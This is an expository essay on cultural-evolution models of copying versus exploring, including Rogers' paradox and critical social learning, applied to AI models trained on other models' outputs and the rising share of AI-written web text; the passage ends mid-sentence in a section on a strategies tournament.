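# Imitation and exploration in populations of AI models trained on each other's outputs

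## Copying, finding out, and how AI models come to train on AI text

Cultural evolution is the study of how skills, beliefs and habits spread and change as people, and some other animals, learn them from one another. Much of the field concerns the choice every learner faces between copying what somebody else already does and finding out for oneself, which takes more time and effort and can go badly wrong. Biologists and anthropologists have asked for decades what happens to a population as more and more of its learners copy. The question now applies to artificial intelligence too, because a growing share of the text on which developers train new AI models comes from older models and from people who have consulted them.

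The anthropologist Alan Rogers argued in 1988 that copying spreads because it takes less effort than finding things out, and that it stops spreading only when the population does no better than one that never copied. The closest concern in AI is model collapse, in which models degrade over successive rounds of training on model output. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) connects the two literatures and treats training on another model's output as social learning. Whether Rogers' conclusion holds for AI models depends on how companies make them and where their training text comes from.

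### The vocabulary of copying

Copying, also called imitation or social learning, means acquiring a behaviour or belief from another learner's output. Exploration, or individual learning, means acquiring one directly from the world by trial, observation or experiment, which takes effort and can be risky. For example, a forager copies by eating what the neighbours eat and explores by trying an unfamiliar mushroom.

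The payoff of a strategy is its net benefit to the user. In biology the payoff is fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, and a strategy with higher fitness becomes more common in the next generation. In culture a strategy can spread without births or deaths, because people notice what works and switch to it. Copiers do well while they are rare, since most of the people around them have found things out for themselves. As copiers become more common, they increasingly copy one another and their payoff drops. The population reaches an equilibrium when the strategies in use have equal payoffs, so none becomes more common. Such a mixture is evolutionarily stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For example, if there were a few extra copiers, copiers would do worse than explorers and their number would fall again.

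These models are deliberately crude. Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, object that Rogers' agents either always copy or always explore, whereas people infer the goals and beliefs behind others' actions and copy selectively. When later theorists made the agents cleverer, Rogers' pessimistic result no longer held. So whether it applies to AI models depends largely on how they learn.

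### How a language model is made

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to one, is a probability distribution. A few common continuations usually hold most of the probability. The rest lies in the tail, the great many outcomes that are each rare: unusual words, minority opinions, facts that only a few pages record. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

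p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Pretraining is the longest stage. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens, and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the process as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models on this basis). The usual yardstick is perplexity on text held out from training. If N is the number of tokens, then

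perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(next token) ).

A model that assigns a probability of 1/10 to every actual next token has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the cross-entropy loss.

By this measure the leading models are improving quickly. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from those figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. This is evidence against the view that synthetic text has already ruined the newest models. But perplexity is an average dominated by common patterns, so a model that is getting better at ordinary text could also be losing rare facts, with little effect on the average.

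Fine-tuning follows pretraining and trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. Preference tuning then shifts the model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. In reinforcement learning on checked tasks, the model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, an automatic test scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples are copying in the sense above. Reinforcement learning against a test is closer to exploration, because the correction comes from the test rather than from another learner's output. Preference tuning fits neither category well, because the model tries things out but learns about people's taste.

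A program generates text by sampling one token at a time from the model's distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two possible continuations have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The rarer one appears one time in ten at temperature 1, about one time in eighty at 0.5, and one time in four at 2. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that, over repeated rounds of training, a low temperature removes rare events from the generated text that becomes the next training set.

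Fresh data are data that someone produces from the world, usually by observing it and writing about it, while synthetic data are data that a model produces. Le defines a lineage as a sequence of models in which each new generation trains on a mixture of fresh data (a share f) and data sampled from the previous generation (a share 1 − f).

### How one model's output reaches another

AI text also gets into training data through the public web, a route that nobody planned. People and firms publish model output on their pages, rarely labeling it, and the next web crawl collects it along with everything else.

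Developers also make synthetic data on purpose, because human text falls far short of what ever larger training runs require (Yu and Xiong, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, 2026). Synthetic data is now a standard component of training, according to Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They generated over a trillion tokens in their experiments and released an open dataset of 486 billion. Commercial efforts are larger. The data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). The full data mix for the largest Trinity model was 20 trillion tokens.

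In the rephrasing method described in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a generator model rewrites each real document as an English Wikipedia article, at temperature 1. The rewritten versions average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source collection. Each training sequence is then filled from one of two streams, one containing only real documents and the other containing both real and rewritten documents. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a wholly synthetic training set of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, generated from 58,000 Wikipedia articles.

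In all these recipes the generator works from a human document, which is a milder kind of copying than in Le's experiments, where a model writes without a source document and its successor learns from the result. Yu and Xiong found no collapse when they trained small models, of up to 2 billion weights, on faithful rewritings of a limited human corpus. The rewritings were worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition of the same text. They tested only the training of single models, though, so their result is little evidence about a long lineage. Rewriting also cannot add facts that the source lacked.

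Distillation is even more direct. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", often to get a smaller and cheaper model, and sometimes the teacher belongs to a competitor. *It's All Training* reports that laboratories also include other models' written-out reasoning in pretraining, such as that of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model trained on another's outputs can pick up traits that the text doesn't appear to contain. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which researchers gave a teacher model a fondness for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A student trained on the data became fond of owls too, even after filtering. The effect did not appear when teacher and student started from different base models.

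In the last route, a person asks a chatbot a question, believes the answer and repeats it in their own words in a report or forum post. Crawlers and any software that looks for machine-like wording treat the post as human text, even though its content is copied from a model's output. Le also emphasizes that a person who asks a model instead of finding out for themselves doesn't write down anything new, so heavy use of models can shrink the supply of fresh data that later models depend on.

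### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates of how much online text is AI-generated differ a good deal, partly because some count new pages and others count everything online. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined new pages, using monthly samples from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025. The researchers ran the longest English paragraph on each page through Pangram v3, a commercial AI-text detector. By mid-2025 it classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They did not correct this figure for the detector's errors. The AI-written pages were more similar to one another in meaning than the human-written ones (an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053), but the researchers found no significant link between the amount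 of AI text and the rate of false statements.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate for the whole web, including old pages, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use for pretraining, and scored them with two detectors. To estimate the false alarm rate on real web pages, they treated every flagged page from before 2022 as a false alarm. They used labelled test collections to estimate how much AI text the detectors miss. After correcting for both errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9 to 24.4. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

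That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used pages from the same archive and the open version of Pangram, which was also the main detector in the study by Visokay and colleagues. It found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues report 32.8% for pages purely in English. Pew did not correct for AI text that the detector missed, but this explains only part of the gap. In outside tests, the detector misses somewhat more than a quarter of fully machine-written English text, and allowing for this would raise 10% to perhaps 13%. Visokay and colleagues also used a looser cut-off, which flagged 4.5% of their older English pages, while Pew's flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. They left out very short pages, where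 AI text seems to be less common. Their second detector performed barely better than chance on web pages, so their correction relies mainly on the first.

Between a tenth and a third of English web pages probably contained substantial AI text by the middle of 2026, depending on how much editing counts. The share is higher for new pages. Pew Research Center's figure for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is 35%, which matches that of Dolezal and colleagues. But Pew could find a publication date on only 10 to 15% of pages, and both studies rely on detectors from the same firm.

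These figures don't measure the synthetic share of any developer's training data, because developers filter and weight what they crawl. AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate rates of 29.5% for .com pages and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages, with the lowest rates on the most-linked sites. The crawler can't reach most of the content on large social platforms. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier work in which detectors classified roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora as AI-generated, compared with just over 5% of new English Wikipedia entries.

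### Where the comparison fits and where it is loose

The two fields line up as follows. The letters are the ones that the formal models use.

| Cultural evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Learner | A model in training |
| Individual whom the learner copies | An earlier model, by way of its text |
| Generation | One round of training, usually ending in a release |
| Copying | Training on synthetic data |
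| Explorer | Whoever produces fresh data |
| Cost of exploring (c) | The time and money it takes to find something out and write it down |
| Chance per generation that the right answer changes (u) | Laws, prices, software and office-holders that change between releases |
| Payoff | Accuracy for users, revenue for the developer |

In biology, strategies spread because their bearers survive, but companies choose which AI models get successors and what those successors train on. A developer can test a new model on human text, discard it if it has got worse, and go back to an archive from before 2022. A population of foragers can do none of these things. Rogers' equilibrium therefore does not follow automatically for the models themselves. It is more likely to hold among their users, which is where Le looks for it, because users decide individually whether to ask a model or find out for themselves,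 and will probably drift towards whichever takes less effort for the result.

Scale is another difference. A copier in Rogers' model picks a random member of the previous generation, so a thousand copiers consult something like a thousand sources, and their mistakes vary. A single AI model can serve a billion people. Pew found that about half of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them every day. If one widely used model has a fact wrong, a very large number of people get the same wrong answer in the same week, and some of them post it where the next crawl will collect it. But a correction also reaches everyone at the next update, faster than corrections usually spread between people.

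Models can also explore. When a model writes a program, runs it and records the result, or finds a proof that a proof checker accepts, the record contains something no earlier text did. It is fresh data by the definition above, although a detector would classify it as AI text. Much human writing, meanwhile, is copied from other human writing. The machine-written share of the web is therefore at best a rough estimate of 1 − f, and it could be too high or too low.

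## Rogers' model: why cheap copying can leave a population no better off

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Alan Rogers (1988) tried to settle a dispute in 1980s anthropology. Critics of sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection, held that biology constrains culture too weakly to matter. Sociobiologists replied that if cultural behaviour lowered people's fitness, natural selection would have removed the capacity for culture. Rogers tested both claims on an imaginary species, the "snerdwump", which has a very simple form of culture. If either claim were true of evolution in general, it would have to be true of snerdwumps, but neither was.

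Some snerdwumps explore, and the others copy a random member of the previous generation. From time to time the environment changes and old behaviour stops working. Snerdwumps inherit their way of learning, so natural selection acts on it.

### The equilibrium, step by step

A simpler version of the model gives the same result. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. In each generation the right answer changes with probability u, making every older answer wrong. Explorers always find the right answer, but exploring subtracts c from their score, so they get 1 − c whatever the others do. Copying subtracts nothing. Let h be the share of people who explore and a the chance that a copier ends up with the right answer.

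A copier is right if the answer has not changed since the last generation and the person they copied was right. With probability h that person was an explorer and certainly right. With probability 1 − h they were a copier, who was right with probability a. In the long run, therefore,

a = (1 − u) · [h + (1 − h) · a],

and solving for a gives

a = (1 − u)h / (1 − (1 − u)(1 − h)).

Rogers arrived at the same expression by tracing each copied answer back to the explorer who found it. The chance that the explorer found it τ generations ago is h(1 − h)^(τ−1), and the chance that it is still good is (1 − u)^τ. Multiplying the two and summing over all τ gives the formula above. His environment has only two states, and a disturbance leaves it in either one with equal probability, so his u is twice the chance that the state actually changes.

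Copying spreads while a is greater than 1 − c and declines when it is smaller. At equilibrium a = 1 − c, which means that

h = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u)).

Everyone then earns 1 − c, the same as if nobody had copied. Copying can get started only if u is smaller than c, because only then does the formula give an h below 1. Otherwise, the world changes too fast for copying to be worthwhile, and everyone explores.

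Suppose that the right answer changes once in 20 generations on average (u = 0.05) and that exploring costs 30% of the value of a right answer (c = 0.3). Explorers always earn 0.70. The other figures depend on how many of them there are:

| Share who explore (h) | Payoff of copiers (a) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (first copier) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 38% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
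| 20% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 12% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The first copier earns 0.95 against the explorers' 0.70, so copying spreads until only about 12% still explore and everyone earns 0.70 again. About 74% of the population now has the right answer, compared with 100% when everyone explored. The payoff gained by exploring less exactly equals the payoff lost to additional mistakes.

If everyone stopped exploring, a population that started out right would have accuracy (1 − u)^t after t generations. With u = 0.05, that is about 0.36 after 20 generations, and it keeps falling towards zero. In the model this doesn't happen, because exploring becomes the better choice as soon as copies are less than 70% accurate.

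The rate of change u affects how many people explore but not the average payoff. If the answer changed only once in 100 generations, the share of explorers would fall to 2.4% and everyone would still earn 0.70. If copying also reduced a person's payoff, making that loss smaller wouldn't raise the average either, because more people would copy until the advantage was gone. Reducing c, the payoff lost by exploring, does raise the average. With c = 0.2, the share of explorers rises to 21% and everyone earns 0.80, including copiers.

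More surprisingly, people are right more often when the environment changes faster, because more of them explore. At equilibrium the share of the population with the right answer is (1 − c)/(1 − u), which rises from 74% to 88% if u goes from 0.05 to 0.2. Rogers instead measured the correlation between behaviour and environment. He calculated that a population in which 90% copy can reach a correlation of 0.9 only if the environment changes about once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans. He suggested that this might explain why simple evolutionary models, which ignore culture, had predicted the food choices of the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, since the supply of different foods may change too fast for tradition to be a good guide. He expected such models to do worse on hunting techniques, which are hard to discover alone and slow to go out of date.

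### A result about averages

The table also shows that copying can benefit the population. With these numbers, the average payoff peaks at 0.81 when 38% of the population explores, well above what a population of only explorers earns. But at that point a copier earns 0.88 and an explorer 0.70, so explorers do better by switching to copying. Nothing stops copying from spreading too far, and the population loses the gain. Too few people explore because an explorer does all the work of making a discovery while others get much of the benefit.

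Rogers thought that human culture plainly does help people, so he concluded that his model must have left out whatever explains the benefit. Later authors named his result Rogers' paradox, although Deffner and McElreath (2022) remark in *When does selection favor learning from the old?* that it is paradoxical only in that it contradicts many researchers' intuitions.

The equilibrium is also an average over time, and the population fluctuates around it. Mesoudi's *Model 18*, an online tutorial, simulates 10,000 agents whose environment changes once every ten generations on average. Explorers find the right answer only half the time. Copiers make up about 80% of the population, but their share varies widely. Each change makes all copied answers wrong at once, and explorers then do better than copiers until enough explorers have found the new answer to make copying worthwhile again. When the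 penalty for exploring is halved, the share of copiers drops to about half. The paradox disappears if the environment never changes, because copiers then take over almost completely and the average payoff rises clearly above that of explorers.

The model also assumes that the value of an answer doesn't depend on how many others give it. Rogers thought this assumption reasonable for farming or foraging but unlikely to hold for social behaviour. His model is a poor guide to conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, because the right answer there is to do what others do.

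### Why the result is hard to escape

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined how much the result depends on Rogers' assumptions in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995). They found that it holds under many changes to the model as long as copying's only benefit is saving the copier the effort of exploring. For culture to raise the average, it must make people's own learning more accurate or easier.

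An explorer's payoff depends on the world and on the effort of exploring, and copiers don't affect either. As long as some people explore, some copy and each can switch to whichever does better, both groups must end up with the same payoff. The population's average payoff then equals an explorer's, however fast, easy or faithful the copying is. Copying can raise the average if it helps people explore, or if it works so well that exploring dies out and the copied behavior doesn't become outdated, as in a world that never changes.

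Wu and colleagues object to Rogers' fixed types, but his argument also works if each individual inherits a tendency to copy some of the time. A population in which everyone explores at random 12% of the time earns the same 0.70 as one in which 12% always explore. The simplification that matters is that individuals copy or explore regardless of what they know. Critical learners, who copy first and explore only if the copy fails a check, can earn more than explorers because copying saves them much of the effort of exploring without leaving them stuck with a bad answer.

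The model's more serious omission seems to be the accumulation of knowledge. Boyd and Richerson (1996) note that most culture in other animals consists of behaviours that individuals can and do learn by themselves. People, however, build on what earlier generations knew, and nobody could invent a modern tool alone. *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (Ehn and Laland, 2012) therefore replaces Rogers' single right answer with an open-ended series of improvements, each worth one more unit of fitness. In its main example, an explorer has an 85% chance of achieving each further step, and a copier has a 99% chance of reproducing each step correctly.

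The paradox came back, and if everyone copied, there would eventually be no knowledge left to copy. This is because pure copiers never improve anything, and the explorers in the model start from nothing each time, so they don't benefit from what their society already knows. Knowledge can make exploring more productive only if it reaches the people who explore. A large stock of knowledge therefore doesn't protect a population by itself. This applies to AI models too, since the size of a training corpus doesn't show whether anyone is using it to discover more.

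### What age structure changes

Rogers' snerdwumps all learn at the same time and die at the same time. Deffner and McElreath gave them overlapping generations. Juveniles learn once, either by copying an adult or by exploring, and adults reproduce but no longer learn. Average fitness, measured as the population's growth rate, was still the same as with explorers alone, so the paradox remained.

If the right behaviour helps an animal to stay alive, animals with the wrong behaviour die sooner. Older animals are therefore more often right, and juveniles benefit from copying adults. Deffner and McElreath call this sorting by survival demographic filtering. In one comparison, explorers succeeded half the time and the environment changed once in 100 time steps. 98% of the population copied when the right behaviour improved survival (a 0.93 chance of surviving each time step, against 0.85 for the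 wrong behaviour), compared with 38% when it improved only fertility.

With filtering and copying together, the share of individuals with the right behaviour rose well above the 50% that explorers could reach, and after a long enough period without change nearly everyone had it. But the population recovered more slowly after each change, because so few individuals were exploring. A population can therefore look well informed for a long time while it becomes less able to notice that the world has changed.

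This doesn't mean that copying the old is always wise. In a population that is growing slowly or not at all, older animals are better adapted than younger ones only if

p < 1 − u/(1 − σ),

where p is the chance that a juvenile acquires the right behaviour and σ is the survival rate with the wrong behaviour divided by the rate with the right one. With the survival rates above and u = 0.01, older animals are the better guides if fewer than about 88% of juveniles get it right. If the environment changes five times as often, the threshold drops to about 42%. In simulations of a changing environment, a preference for older models evolved only when copying sometimes failed. Otherwise nearly everyone was already right in the conditions that would have favoured it. When the environment changed often, but not often enough to make most individuals explore, a preference for the young evolved.

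Lifespan also affects the balance between copying and exploring. *The importance of life history and population regulation* (Deffner and McElreath, 2020) reports simulations in which, unexpectedly, short lives with many births favoured copying, while long lives favoured exploring. A long-lived animal has more time to make up for what it loses by exploring, and the adults it might copy are more likely to have learned before the environment last changed. When animals lost very little by exploring, the difference mostly disappeared.

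The web also has a mix of old and new pages, but being wrong doesn't remove a page. Links and search rankings may make wrong pages less likely to be copied. If they don't, the old pages that a model copies are no more likely to be right than new ones.

### Whom people copy, and where

Copying at random is an odd assumption, because people usually have some idea of who is doing well. *Meta-control of social learning strategies* simulated populations that mixed explorers with different kinds of copier. In these simulations, copying the most successful gave the best adaptation after a change when there was little uncertainty. With more uncertainty, populations with conformist copiers, who favour whatever is common, earned higher average rewards. This is plausibly because, when rewards are noisy, the person who seems most successful may only have been lucky. Copying successful people can make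 copied answers more accurate, but it doesn't help explorers. By Boyd and Richerson's argument, it raises the population's average only if it also improves exploration or makes exploration unnecessary.

Location has a larger effect on Rogers' result. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, placed 6,400 individuals on a square grid. When individuals could copy anyone and offspring could settle anywhere, the results were close to Rogers'. When individuals copied neighbours and offspring settled next to their parents, copying often spread further than Rogers predicted, sometimes to almost the whole population, and average fitness fell below that of a population of explorers alone.

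This happens at the borders between groups. A copier next to an explorer gets up-to-date answers without exploring and has more offspring than the explorer, so the border moves into the explorers' territory. Copiers far behind the border mostly copy each other's outdated answers and do badly, but no explorers are close enough to replace them. If an explorer appears there by mutation, neighbouring copiers soon use its discovery and do better than it does. In a version of the model where survival depended on fitness, the population shrank and in some conditions died out. Average fitness can therefore be lower than Rogers predicted.

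Copying neighbours made no difference, however, if offspring could settle anywhere. This limits how far the result applies to people, who can adopt a new way of learning without inheriting it from a parent nearby. The result is more relevant where habits spread locally, such as in an office where people see a colleague save time by asking a chatbot but don't see the resulting mistakes elsewhere.

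The same simulations relaxed the assumption that one answer is right and all others are worthless. Answers lay on a ring, and in the standard version the payoff halved with each step away from the best one. With only ten possible answers and a fitness penalty for exploring, local copying could raise average fitness above the explorers' level, an exception to Rogers' result. This happened because the young learned their parents' behaviour before settling. Successful parents had more young, so more good answers were available nearby. The benefit disappeared when newborns started with random behaviour instead. Copying also did worse when the best answer varied from place to place, because an answer that was right for a neighbour could be wrong for the copier.

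### Rare, large changes

In Rogers' model, a fall in accuracy soon makes exploring attractive again. Hal Whitehead and Peter Richerson asked in 2009 whether this correction still works when the environment changes as real environments do. Many simulations use white noise, in which fast and slow fluctuations are equally strong. In red noise, slow fluctuations dominate, so long quiet periods end in large changes. According to *The Importance of Noise Colour in Simulations of Evolutionary Systems*, most real environmental records are red or an intermediate type called pink.

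Whitehead and Richerson found that a population can lose its explorers during periods when nothing important changes. Exploring takes effort every generation and brings almost no benefit in these periods, so conformist copiers replace explorers. When a large change then comes, too few individuals are left to find out what works, and the population collapses or dies out. Richerson told Jones (2009), in *Conformists may kill civilizations*, that the mix that evolves in quiet times has "too little individual learning to cope with rarer big changes".

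There is already a hint of this in Rogers' formulas. With u = 0.05, the 12% who explore would bring half of the population back to the right answer about five generations after a change. With u = 0.01, only 2.4% explore and the same recovery takes about 29 generations, if the share of explorers doesn't grow. These figures are for random copying. Conformist copying makes recovery harder, because right after a change the new answer is rare and conformists tend to ignore rare behaviour.

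The authors suggested that their model might help explain the collapse of Maya civilisation and the end of the Norse settlements in Greenland, where settlers kept to Scandinavian ways as the climate worsened instead of adopting the Inuit's more effective methods. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it. Luke Rendell, who was not involved in the study, told Jones it was plausible that a population could copy itself to extinction, but that researchers lacked the data on human learning needed to test such models.

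Later simulations also cast doubt on some of the details. Bullinaria, in *Effect of Environmental Change Distribution on Artificial Life Simulations*, points out that changing the colour of the noise usually changes the total amount of environmental change as well. When he made the totals equal, colour had very little effect, and the results depended mainly on how much the environment changed. Populations relied almost entirely on copying and rarely collapsed when there was little change, and they kept exploring when there was a great deal. They collapsed fastest at intermediate amounts of change, which were small enough for copying to replace exploring but large enough to make copied behaviour fail.

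The two studies disagree about whether copying the most successful individuals makes a population safer. Whitehead and Richerson found that it does, and Whitehead recommended it to human societies. In Bullinaria's simulations, the populations that copied the best performers were the ones that collapsed, while those that copied at random almost never did. Copying the best gave higher performance as long as things went well, and exploring almost disappeared. Random copying worked less well, so exploring remained worthwhile even in calm conditions.

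The models differ in many ways, so neither result is conclusive. But Bullinaria's is more worrying for AI, because users and developers tend to copy whichever model scores best. If that model is good enough, few people will have a reason to check its answers against the world, and the lack of checking will become apparent only when something changes.

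## Strategies that combine copying with checking and exploring

In Rogers' model, a population that mixes pure copiers and pure explorers ends up no better off than explorers alone. The same is true of a population whose members choose between copying and exploring at random. People can do better if they check what they have copied and explore only if it is wrong. In the earlier example, where the right answer changes once in 20 generations and exploring reduces the payoff from a right answer by 30%, checking copies can raise the average payoff from 0.70 to about 0.93.

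### Exploring only when the copy fails

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, gave the checking strategy its name. Critical learners end up wrong only if the copy is wrong and exploring fails too. If p_copy and p_explore are the chances that each method succeeds, then

chance of a right answer = 1 − (1 − p_copy)(1 − p_explore).

This formula understates the benefit, because p_copy rises as more of the previous generation get the answer right. A second simulation in *Model 18* keeps the settings of the first and adds critical learners. If everyone is a critical learner, about 82% of copies are right. Exploring then corrects half of the remaining errors, so 91% of the population ends up with the right answer, compared with 50% of explorers.

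In the simulation, critical learners took over almost the whole population, and their payoff never fell below that of explorers. Right after a change, all their copies fail, so they explore as everyone else does. Having copied first doesn't lower their payoff, because this version deducts nothing for copying or judging.

Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure exploring. It is evolutionarily stable unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying carries a much larger fitness penalty than exploring. How often exploring succeeds has little effect on whether critical learning is stable.

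The order of the two steps does not affect the chance of success, since the formula is symmetrical, but it does affect how often learners have to explore. Critical learners explore only when a copy fails, whereas those who explore first always have to do it. Rendell and colleagues nevertheless found conditions in their grid simulations where exploring first was better, and some where plain random copying beat both. Their critical learners could tell that a copied behaviour was wrong without knowing what was right, and they had to accept whatever exploring produced, even if it was worse than the copy they had rejected. Ehn and Laland conclude that copying first is best when copies are accurate and exploring rarely works, and exploring first is best in the opposite case.

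### What happens when checking has a cost

A check usually takes some effort. Let c_v be its cost and a the chance that a copied answer is right. If exploring always succeeds, a person who checks earns

1 − c_v − (1 − a)c,

because they pay for the check every time and for exploring only when the copy is wrong. Suppose that a check costs 0.05 and everyone checks. Everyone then ends up with the right answer, and a copy goes wrong only if the answer has changed since the last generation, so a = 0.95. The average payoff is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.935.

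Someone who copies without checking would earn 0.95 in that population, so unchecked copying comes back. As it spreads, copies become less accurate, until people who check and people who don't earn the same:

a = 1 − c_v − (1 − a)c, which gives a = 1 − c_v/(1 − c).

With these numbers, a is 0.929. A copier's payoff equals a, so everyone earns 0.929. About 68% of the population checks and 32% copies. This equilibrium is stable because if more of the population checked, copies would become more accurate and checking would be less worthwhile, so some would stop. Explorers can't return to the population because they would earn only 0.70.

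Le proved this result for a population that also contains explorers. The proof requires c_v to be smaller than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 here. At Rogers' equilibrium a copy is right with probability 1 − c, so a person who checks earns 1 − c_v − c², which is more than an explorer's 1 − c only if c_v is below this limit. The limit is lower than c because three copies in ten are wrong at this equilibrium, and anyone who checks a wrong copy must then explore as well, losing both c_v and c.

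The payoff depends heavily on the cost of the check:

| Cost of checking (c_v) | Share who check | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.975 |
| 0.05 | 68% | 0.929 |
| 0.10 | 32% | 0.857 |
| 0.15 | 19% | 0.786 |
| 0.20 | 13% | 0.714 |
| 0.21 or more | none (12% explore) | 0.700 |

In the first row, copiers would need an accuracy above 0.95 to do as well as those who check, which is impossible when 5% of answers change each generation, so everyone checks. In the rows below, some still benefit from others' checking without contributing. This free-riding eliminated the whole gain from copying in Rogers' population, but here it reduces the gain very little when checking takes little effort (0.929 instead of 0.935).

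The population also explores less than in Rogers' model. When the penalty for checking is 0.05, about 5% of people explore in an average generation, compared with 12% at Rogers' equilibrium, yet 98% have the right answer instead of 74%. Rogers' explorers mostly rediscover what others already know, while critical learners explore only when the answer they copied has failed, which is when a new answer is most useful to the next generation.

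Le derived the result for people who ask an AI model and may check its answers. The figures above are for the simpler case in which people copy one another and models write nothing themselves. Le's simulations started from several mixtures of strategies and reached the predicted payoffs. They used the same assumptions as the proof, so they confirm the algebra but are little evidence of how real people behave.

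### How good is good enough

So far, answers have been either right or wrong, but when knowledge accumulates, a critical learner must decide how good a copy has to be to accept it. In Ehn and Laland's model of open-ended improvements, a copy is acceptable if it contains at least k steps. Learners who copy that many steps don't try to add more. As a result, much of the population gets stuck at that level, and few discover anything better.

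If the threshold is too low, the average payoff falls as critical learners take over, and the population can end up worse off than explorers. In one example with diminishing returns, a threshold of one step was too low to solve the paradox. A threshold of three steps was best for the individual, but six gave the highest average payoff because others could copy the additional improvements. Self-interest therefore leads people to stop improving too early, even when everyone checks.

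Ehn and Laland also tried a strategy they call the individual refiner, which copies first and then always explores further, however good the copy is. Refiners accumulated far more knowledge over the generations than any other strategy. When each further step was worth as much as the last, critical learning wasn't stable, because natural selection kept raising the threshold for accepting a copy until critical learners behaved like refiners. So a check that only separates acceptable from unacceptable answers can keep a population from getting worse without helping it improve.

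### When random mixing is enough

Random mixing doesn't help in Rogers' model, where each person learns only once and copying and exploring have equal payoffs at equilibrium.

Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, reached a different conclusion by letting agents try again. A multiarmed bandit is a slot machine with several arms, and a restless one has payouts that change over time. This model has one good arm and an unlimited number of bad ones. Agents act one at a time, in random order. Those who know the good arm use it and collect a payoff of 1. The others either search at random or copy, and copying can succeed only if another agent knows the good arm. From time to time the good arm goes bad and another replaces it, so everyone has to start again.

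Suppose there are ten agents, searching succeeds 30% of the time and copying 80%, and the good arm changes about once every five actions per agent. Agents who only search know the good arm 59.5% of the time. If each agent must either always search or always copy, then in a group of two searchers and eight copiers both types do about equally well and nobody gains from copying, as Rogers would predict. But if each agent can choose how often to copy, in equilibrium they all copy on about 71% of attempts and know the good arm 63.7% of the time. An agent in that population who only copied would know it 63.3% of the time.

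Mixing copying and searching helps because only searching works right after a change, when no agent knows the good arm, but copying is much faster once one has found it. An agent that switches between them is never stuck for long. The agents still copy too much. If all of them copied on only 48% of attempts, they would know the good arm 66.6% of the time, but each would then do better by copying more and leaving the searching to others.

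The key assumption is that agents know whether they have the good arm. They keep it if they do and try again if they don't, and copying never gives them a bad one. In effect, agents can check their answers perfectly without using any resources. Nakayama and colleagues do solve the paradox with random mixing, but their agents choose randomly only after finding that they have no good answer.

### The social learning strategies tournament

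Theorists can analyse only a few simple strategies by hand. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) reports a computer tournament of strategies, open to anyone, with a first prize of €10,000. It attracted 104 entries, mostly from academics, though two high school students came tenth.

The simulated environment had 100 possible behaviours. Most had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and each payoff could change in any round. Agents had three moves. *Innovate* revealed the payoff of a randomly chosen behaviour that was new to the agent. *Observe* showed what one or more other agents were doing and roughly what they earned from it, sometimes with errors. *Exploit* used a behaviour the agent already knew, and was the only move that earned anything. Every move took one round, so copying took as long as exploring. Agents died at random, and those with higher average earnings over their lifetimes had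 more offspring, which inherited their strategy.

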